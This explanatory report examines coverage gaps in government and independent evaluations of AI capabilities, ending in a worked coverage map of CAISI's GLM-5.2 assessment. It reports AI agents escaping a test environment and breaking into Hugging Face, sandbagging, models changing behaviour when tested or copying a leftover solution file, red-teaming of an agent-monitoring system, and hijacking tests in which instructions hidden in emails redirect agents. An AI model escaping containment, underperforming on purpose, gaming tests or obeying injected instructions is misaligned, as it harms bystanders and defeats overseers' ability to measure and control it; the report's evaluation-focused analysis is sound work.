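# Coverage gaps in third-party and government evaluations of AI capabilities

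## What outside evaluations test and what a coverage gap is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Developers run these tests on their own models. Outside evaluators are government institutes and independent organisations that test models they did not develop. Companies, buyers and lawmakers rely on the results and usually cannot repeat the tests themselves. Every evaluation leaves something out. A coverage gap is a capability, test condition or model version that the evaluation did not cover and that matters to a decision, so whether an omission is a gap depends on the decision. For example, someone protecting a hospital's computers does not need to know how well a model plays chess, so an evaluation that omits chess has no gap for that person.

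### Who runs the tests and who uses the results

Government evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, and the European Commission's AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. Independent evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

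The institutes are young and have often changed their names. The British one has built up its testing since November 2023. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), or in 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The Trump administration turned it into CAISI, a plan that NIST (2025) set out in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,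 according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Since November 2024 an international network has linked the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around a 2026 meeting in Seoul, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

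Developers use evaluation results to decide whether a model is ready for release and which protections it needs. Many company safety frameworks impose further duties when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sees a role for outside evaluators in confirming that a company's own tests measure the relevant capabilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes scores as standing in for capabilities that customers cannot assess for themselves. The US government is also a customer, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement, according to NIST.

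The law mostly leaves testing to the companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 legal and policy provisions in twenty jurisdictions outside the two AI superpowers. It counts 90 that provide for self-assessment and 30 that allow assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups. In the United States, an Illinois law of July 2026 will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists this law among several state measures. But UK AISI, looking back on its first year, judged the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

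### One evaluation, from access to report

The distinctions that follow use an invented example in which a developer is about to release a model. A health ministry official has to advise hospitals whether the release will make it easier for criminals to break into their networks. An outside evaluator runs 200 hacking tasks on the model and reports "no serious capability found".

The developer first gives the evaluator a way to query the model, and the two sides agree on dates and scope. Time is often short. NPR, citing SecureBio's own disclosure, reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, cut down its assessment to fit, and then received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the working conditions of outside evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. The AI Security Institute has said that a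 few days is enough for its lightest tier of automated tests, while a deep assessment with human experts can take several weeks.

Next the evaluator decides what to measure. UK AISI builds its tests around a threat model, which describes who could use an AI model to cause which harm, and by what steps. In the hospital example, a criminal group of modest skill might use the model to get into one computer, move from machine to machine until it reaches the patient records, and lock them for ransom. The evaluator then picks tests relevant to those steps. It can have experts test the model by hand, or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only internet search. Both are slow, so our evaluator chooses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In each task, a short piece of text called the "flag" is hidden on a practice computer system,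 and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag.

An evaluation must also fix the test conditions: the model version, the tools the model may use, the language, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, while others, such as input and output filters, are part of the system around it. Within these conditions, evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or further training. This is called elicitation, and it matters because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one.

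Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the evaluator tunes its prompts on the tasks it later scores. To avoid this, *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final run, as a starting point. This advice was written for automatically scored tests but largely applies to this kind too. Under this split, an evaluator with 200 tasks in all would report a score on only 40 to 60. Our evaluator tuned its prompts on a separate set of tasks, so it can report a score on all 200.

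The evaluator starts with a small run to catch faults before they cost money. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the model received and produced, and to read the transcripts of failed attempts in particular, because a total score does not show whether the model lacked the skill, misread the instructions or refused. Some evaluators publish their reports in full; in other cases the public sees only a few lines in the developer's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Either way, the reader needs a scope statement, which sets out what the evaluator tested, under which conditions, what it did not test, and what the results support. The report in our example has no scope statement, only the number 200 and the words "no serious capability found".

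### Five ways the result can fall short

Suppose all 200 tasks involve breaking into websites. The hospital threat model depends on movement from machine to machine after the break-in, which no task tests. This is the simplest kind of coverage gap, in which the evaluation did not test the domain that matters. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, and concluded that a low score in one area does not settle how much the model could help in another. A coverage map is a table that compares the capabilities and conditions that matter with those an evaluation tested. In this case, the row for movement between machines would be empty.

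Or suppose the tasks did include movement through a network, but the model had one attempt at each, little computing time and no scanning tools, and its safeguards stayed on. Then the evaluator *tested the domain under weak conditions*. This is also a coverage gap for the official, because criminals could create the untested conditions by trying again, buying more computing time and attaching tools. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but other conditions may remain weak. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Whether conditions are too weak depends on the decision, though.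 If the official only wanted to know what an ordinary customer can get from the public product, it would be right to test with safeguards on.

In a third variant, the tasks and conditions are good, but the developer keeps training the model after the test and releases the later version with web search attached. The evaluator has *tested a different model version*. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding holds only within its "evaluation boundary", which covers the version, the connected tools and the permitted uses, and that an update calls for a new review. The gap may be harmless. For example, a small correction to the model's tone is unlikely to improve its hacking ability. But the official cannot tell a small change from a large one unless someone discloses what changed or repeats the test.

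The next fault, that *the test measured something else*, is different from a coverage gap. If the 200 "hacking tasks" were really multiple-choice questions about hacking terms, with no practice system to break into, they would test recall of facts, while the report would claim a finding about the ability to act. Specialists call this a failure of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure the concept it is supposed to. NAAIMES warns that automatic scoring encourages this fault, because evaluators come to favour whatever a machine can mark. Such errors can also raise a score, as when a model finds a solution file left in the test environment and copies the answer.

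For the official's immediate purposes, a capability measured wrongly is nearly the same as one not tested, but the distinction matters for finding and repairing the fault. On a coverage map the row for hacking looks full, and another 200 questions of the same kind would make it look fuller without fixing the problem. Only someone who reads the tasks will notice, and the remedy is to replace the test.

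In the final case, *the finding exists but was not published*. The evaluator may have run the right tasks on the right version and learned that the model moves through networks rather well, but recorded this in an annex that was never released. This is not a coverage gap either, because the testing took place. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST. By November its successor had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reports, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. When nothing is published, an outsider such as the official cannot tell whether the centre tested a given capability. An easy first step is to ask the evaluator, even if security or a contract limits the answer.

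### Capability, tendency and safeguards

The report's phrase is about capability, but the official may read more into it. A capability test measures whether the model can move through a hospital-like network when someone instructs it to. A tendency test (specialists write "propensity") measures what the model is inclined to do, such as whether it stops and reports or breaks in when it is told to back up some files and finds the server locked. A safeguard test checks whether a criminal can get the model's help despite its refusals and filters.

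A model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards can differ. A model may be skilled at hacking and never hack unasked, yet have safeguards that a user can easily bypass with a clever prompt. A finding of "no serious capability" doesn't cover tendencies or safeguards. If that finding is sound, they matter less for this harm, because a model that cannot hack is of little use to an attacker, however willing it is to help. A capability test can also partly measure safeguards. This happens when safeguards stay on during the test, the model refuses 60 of the 200 tasks, and the scorer counts those refusals as failures. Evaluators also told NPR they worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This threatens tendency tests most directly.

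An audit is broader than any of these tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices, based on secure access to non-public information. An auditor in the example might check whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run, and might never give the model a hacking task.

### First, second and third parties

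It also matters who chose the 200 tasks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes first-party evaluation, which the developer does in-house, from second-party evaluation, which it contracts out, and third-party evaluation, which independent people carry out. According to the paper, third-party evaluation has wider coverage, because a company's staff do not have every relevant perspective or skill, and is free from conflicts of interest. In the example, the developer's own team might test websites because it already has good website tests, and a contractor might test them because the contract specified them. An independent group that works with hospitals would be more likely to ask about patient records.

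Many writers use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the company. NPR, for example, uses "embedded third-party partnership" for Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, announced in September 2026, which places evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Kalkar and colleagues describe the evaluation work as a commercial service. If Anthropic pays for it, it is second-party evaluation under the stricter definition. "Outside evaluator" covers both second-party and third-party evaluators, so a reader has to find out separately who paid and who set the questions. Even evaluators who charge no fee depend on developers for access to unreleased models. METR, which otherwise takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its work with such models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

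## Agreeing the scope before testing starts

The evaluator in the hospital example could run its 200 tasks without error and still be unable to tell the official anything about movement between machines, because the two sides left that subject out when they agreed what to test. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Seven choices in such an agreement largely determine what the evaluation can cover.

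| Choice | Gap that a bad choice creates | How it shows in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the domains | Nobody tests a harm that matters to the reader | A list of domains, with no reason for leaving others out |
| Which model version the developer supplies | The results describe a model that differs from the one in use | A product name without a version or date |
| Whether system-level safeguards can be switched off | Refusals hide what the model can do | Many refusals among the failures, or no word on safeguards |
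| Whether the evaluator sees reasoning traces and internal documents | Nobody can tell inability from refusal or deliberate failure | Scores without an account of the failures, and facts that rest on the developer's word |
| How many days the evaluator has | Few attempts, weak elicitation, dropped domains | Missing test dates, or a label such as "preliminary" |
| Who controls publication | None in the testing, but outsiders cannot see the findings | A few lines in a system card, or nothing |
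| Whether the evaluator may retest after an update | Nobody tests the later version | No mention of which changes would make the results out of date |

### Domains, versions and safeguards

Developers can substantially influence the scope of any assessment that uses non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. A government evaluator's domains also depend on its mandate. CAISSI concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Even a good CAISSI report is therefore unlikely to help a health official who worries that chatbots encourage self-harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for wider coverage, including the theft of models and user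 data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The developer also decides which copy of the model to hand over. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most outside evaluators so far have tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved at some point in its training. They reach the checkpoint through an API, a connection over which one computer sends queries to another. Some have received a version from shortly before release, some a variant without the usual refusals, and some a model that the company uses only internally. The right copy to test depends on the decision that the results will inform. The hospital official needs the version that criminals will be able to use, while someone worried about accidents inside the company needs the internal one. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators call for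 outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues in the same article that release is no longer the important barrier, because a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests.

The agreement also settles whether system-level safeguards stay on during the test. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they switched these safeguards off on the American comparison models to measure their maximum capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. With the safeguards on, the American scores might have been lower, and Kimi K3 might have looked closer to its rivals than it is. But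 the 76.2 percent figure does not measure what the public can get from the American models with safeguards on. The distinction matters less for open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which anyone can download. NIST (2026) notes in its summary of tests on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that people who run such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

### Reasoning traces and internal documents

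Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. Suppose the model in the hospital example fails a task that requires it to move from one machine to another. The trace may show that it mistyped an address, refused the task, or failed on purpose. The evaluator can use this to choose which tasks to run again, but it isn't proof, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

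Internal documents matter once the question goes beyond the model itself. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three kinds: infrastructure, such as monitoring systems and isolated test environments; people, through interviews and meetings; and documents, such as incident reports and logs of what AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools) did. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So when an evaluator reports how a developer trained a model or what the developer changed before release, the reader should assume the developer supplied the information unless the report describes a check.

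### Embedded assessments and METR's Frontier Risk Report

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR did the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

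The second took place at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, spent six days on site investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, even on site the investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

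Both assessments were narrow, and neither was a general test of what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to run continuously and to cover at least how a company monitors its agents, how it limits what they may do, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators would see whatever employees in comparable risk or research jobs can see, and a developer that refused a request would have to give a reason. The duty to give reasons may be the most useful of these proposals for coverage, because the evaluator would learn where a gap lies and why it exists.

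Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic chose Accenture, which also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in either company's press release.

METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) drew on non-public information from four developers, and METR did not need their approval to publish it. Those are strong terms in a field where developers often influence publication. But some context was removed before publication without being marked in the text, so readers cannot locate every omission.

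### Days, computing time and retests

SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, which is short even for this field. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks. They also often share one API connection with other testers, and its usage cap prevents them from running large tests in time.

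The Kimi K3 assessment illustrates how such a cap could lead evaluators to miss a capability. In one test, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an evaluator with time for only three attempts would see no complete attack about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate, but they were enough to show that the model could complete the attack.

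Cost can also narrow the scope. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cyber benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Even a thorough test goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire when an important one no longer holds. This requires the developer to announce changes and the evaluator to keep its access. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed further testing after deployment, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards,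 2026). In the hospital example, a similar term would let the evaluator rerun its 200 tasks after the developer added web search.

### Who controls publication

An agreement can provide for a detailed report, a summary, only a statement that the assessment took place, or nothing. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and disclose whether a removal affects the conclusions. A developer with the right to approve the whole text could cite security to cut a merely embarrassing finding.

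A government may stop its own evaluator from publishing. Officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to halt its public model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates the halt to June 2026.

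Yet two assessments appeared in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July and is the centre's last known model assessment. Both concern Chinese models, so the June instruction may have applied only to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The evidence fits an order in June that took full effect only after 23 July. In late November the centre's home page still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

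Some results are public. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre, along with results for roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The centre also kept testing models internally after the June order, so it probably has findings that outsiders cannot read. The terms of the testing are also hard to find out. Officials had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. In November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to release key documents on the government's voluntary testing framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

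Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press's funding ratio of eight to one seems more accurate. *ΗΠΑ*, on the Greek news site reporter.gr, gives the British budget as about £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, compared with $10 million for the American centre. With so little money, the American centre would have to leave out domains or run fewer attempts even if it could publish everything.

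### When an evaluator cannot get the model

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays Politico's original report. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

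UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. But the institute's director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1, which was then available only to certain American organisations. Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access, according to reporter.gr. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports doubt about whether the institute would get Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

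The British government announced a reversal on 12 October. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would be able to test leading models before release, NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he confirmed the institute was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so it is unclear whether the institute has since tested Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If UK AISI has published nothing on a model from those weeks, the reason may be diplomatic, so the lack of a report does not show that the institute thought the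 model harmless.

A developer may also suspend testing. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July 2026 and later resumed them, as it disclosed in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during safety testing earlier in July, so there was good reason to worry that a cyber test could harm a bystander. Even a justified halt creates a gap, though. If our evaluator had booked August for its hacking tasks with a developer that halted testing in the same way, it would have had no model to test. A report from such a period might contain biology results but no cyber results, and the test dates would be the only clue to the reason.

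### Developers' reasons and the evaluators' replies

Security is one reason for developers to limit access. Letting outsiders connect remotely to an unreleased model or its logs creates another way for someone to steal them. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work is safer in this respect because the developer can apply physical controls that are impossible remotely.

They concede that the same arrangement makes trade secrets harder to protect, because evaluators on site will see and overhear things unrelated to their task. Their remedies include supervision, separate working areas, limits on what evaluators may take away, vetting, and cooling-off periods written into contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Inspectors also work on site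 in nuclear power and banking. These comparisons show that confidential inspection can work, but they are weaker evidence that AI developers will agree to it, because the law gives inspectors a right of entry in nuclear power and banking.

Developers may also fear that an evaluator will uncover something that damages their reputation or exposes them to legal action. Charnock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance how to publish findings, redact sensitive information and respond if a court demands documents. That would reduce surprises, but it cannot remove the fear, because an assessment that could never embarrass the developer would be of little use to anyone else.

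Release dates are harder to deal with. An assessment takes staff time, and a competitor may launch first while a developer is still testing. Evaluators suggest standard contracts, a liaison at the company, and testing that starts during training. These save time at the start, but the final version of a model exists only shortly before release, so the tests that matter most to the hospital official would still be late and rushed. A developer could avoid this only by delaying the release until the tests were finished.

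Evaluators have little power to insist on that. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", referring to the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. In September 2026 the heads of six American technology companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation without requiring it. The accompanying code of practice obliges its signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note, but companies can choose whether to sign it.

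## Mapping what a published evaluation covered

A reader can draw up a coverage map from a published evaluation report. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good example because its appendix is detailed enough to fill in most of the map.

### The procedure

1. Choose a reference list of capabilities before reading the results. Otherwise the evaluator's own headings tend to become the list, and every row looks full.
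2. List every test in the report, including those in the appendix.
3. Assign each test to a capability by reading what the tasks require, since a test's name can mislead. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, had a language model do this for six benchmarks at once.
4. Record the number of tasks and the test conditions. If the evaluator gives no figure, write "not stated".
5. Mark each cell of the map as tested, partly tested, untested or not stated.
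6. Compare the report's headline claims with the filled cells.

A capability is marked "tested" if the tasks required the capability itself, and "partly tested" if they required only part of it or measured something close to it. Testing a skill that merely helps with the capability does not count. For example, programming helps with AI research, but a programming test that does not require the model to improve an AI system leaves AI research untested. "Untested" applies when the evaluator says so, or when the report appears to list all its tests and none fits. If the reader cannot tell, the mark is "not stated". All four marks describe only the published report.

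### Choosing the reference list

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a convenient starting point because its list of capabilities and risks is broad and the company under test did not write it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists 14 model capabilities, from offensive hacking to the control of physical systems, and four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission, but anyone can use its list to check what a report on any model covered. The list dates from July 2025, and its drafters call it non-exhaustive. The chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's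 *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

Readers can use a developer's safety framework, the policy in which a company names the dangers it tracks, for the narrower purpose of checking whether an evaluation supports the company's own commitments. But a danger missing from the framework will never appear as a gap. A developer may also have no public framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found none from Z.ai in November 2025, although the company may have published one since. Risk lists from AI suppliers have a similar weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a new risk taxonomy for businesses, whose two creators have a commercial interest in AI.

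The reader's own threat model takes more work but fits the decision best. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU code similarly asks developers for scenarios of how each risk could occur in real conditions. In the hospital example, the official already has three steps to use as rows: the break-in, the movement between machines and the ransom.

The official should also describe the attacker. They could use the description in the code's section on protecting models from theft, which is a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The criminals the official is concerned about are less skilled, so this would be a cautious upper limit.

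Building the map on the threat model makes sense because a broad row in the EU list can obscure an important step. Checking the map against the EU list afterwards can catch harms that the threat model omits.

### The tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks, two kinds of hijacking test and three tests of safeguards. In a hijacking test, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent carry out a malicious task.

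| Test | Number of tasks | What it measured | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive | 285 | Solving hacking challenges | 39.3% |
| PortBench | Not stated | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 41.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 | Fixing reported faults in public software | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad track | Not stated | Short answers to hard science problems | 74.5% |
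| GPQA Diamond | Not stated | Expert multiple-choice science questions | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | Advanced school mathematics | 98.6% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | Advanced school mathematics | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | 58 | Advanced school mathematics | 97.8% |
| Hijacking, public attacks | 4 malicious tasks by 3 routes | Resistance to the best of 31 known attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking, tailored attacks | 1 malicious task by 1 route | Resistance to attacks that a program develops for each model | Between other open-weight models and US models |
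| Cyber safeguards | 30 | Refusal of openly malicious requests | Refused most |
| Refusals during exploit development | 10 | Refusal of hands-on attack work | Never refused |
| Biology safeguards | Not stated | Compliance and detail in answers to sensitive questions | Answered more often than US models |

It is worth recording what each score counts. On ExploitBench, CAISI counts progress towards a working attack, using 16 milestones that run from crashing the program to executing any code the attacker wants. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 percent is therefore not the share of cases in which it took over the browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent without reaching the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws, according to NIST.

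A reader can sometimes check an unclear task count using the reported uncertainty. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as 285 challenges but labels the result "CTF Archive Diamond", which might be a smaller set. The table gives the score as 39.3 ± 2.9. If the model tries each of n tasks once and succeeds on a share p, the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.393 and n = 285, this is 2.9 percentage points, which matches the table, so the two names probably refer to the same 285 tasks.

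Most of the test conditions are in the appendix. CAISI limited ExploitBench to 300 messages per task and set budgets for CTF-Archive and the software tests in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed form that Z.ai also seems to serve to its users. To check this set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. But it did not test Z.ai's online service, and it warns that results there may differ, especially for security and safeguards.

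### The finished map

The next table sets these tests against the 14 capabilities in the EU code, followed by three conditions that matter for an open-weight model.

| Capability or condition | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | Tested | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Partly tested | Detail in biology answers, without accuracy |
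| Serious infringement of fundamental rights | Untested | |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Untested | |
| Autonomous operation | Partly tested | Multi-step hacking and software tasks |
| Learning new tasks | Untested | |
| Long-term planning, forecasting and strategy | Partly tested | Some planning within the same multi-step tasks |
| Reasoning about itself | Untested | |
| Evading human oversight | Untested | |
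| Self-replication and self-improvement | Untested | |
| Automating AI research | Untested | Software tests cover only a helpful skill |
| Processing images, audio and video | Untested | |
| Using tools and computers | Partly tested | Tools in the hacking, software and hijacking tests |
| Controlling physical systems | Untested | |
| *Languages other than English* | Not stated | No separate scores |
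| *Model-level safeguards removed* | Untested | CAISI says so |
| *Z.ai's online service* | Untested | CAISI says so |

One of the 14 capabilities is tested, four are partly tested and nine are untested. Some marks are a matter of judgement. For example, a stricter reader could mark long-term planning untested, because no test measures it separately. The language row is marked "not stated" because CAISI doesn't say whether GLM-5.2 was tested on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test. MMMLU is one of several older benchmarks whose past results CAISI uses in its overall score.

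For the biology row, CAISI measured whether the model answered and how many relevant keywords its answers contained. The questions look like a test of dangerous knowledge, but CAISI says it did not check whether the answers were correct. Detailed answers can easily be wrong. FedScoop reports that models are generally about 50 percent accurate on the DualChem chemistry benchmark, and the best reach roughly 67 percent. GLM-5.2's detailed biology answers show that its safeguards are looser than those of the American models, but not how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

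CAISI also reports which safeguards were active. It switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models for the capability tests but left the model-level safeguards on every model in place. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its model-level safeguards, but CAISI did not test a version without them. The omission probably matters little for exploit development, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in the refusal test. It matters more for biology, where the model refused some requests.

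Measured coverage depends on the reference list. Against the EU code's four named risks, cyber offence is tested, the weapons risk is partly tested, and loss of control and harmful manipulation are untested. The official's three steps give a worse result because they expose gaps within cyber offence. ExploitBench covers only part of the first step, getting into a computer. It tests entry through a browser flaw but not other routes, such as a stolen password. No test covers the other two steps, moving between machines and locking records.

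Five of the nine capability benchmarks have no row because they measure science knowledge or mathematics, which the EU list does not include. Unmatched tests are worth reviewing because they can reveal a capability that the list should have contained. A university choosing a model for its mathematics students, for example, would find these benchmarks more useful than ExploitBench.

### Checking the headline claims

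CAISI's main finding is that GLM-5.2's "overall capabilities" resemble those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. The score behind this claim combines 15 benchmarks in cyber security, software, science and mathematics. "Overall" therefore refers only to these four domains, not to the nine untested rows.

CAISI combines the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from human testing that gives each model an ability value θ and each task a difficulty value δ. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's chart, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent.

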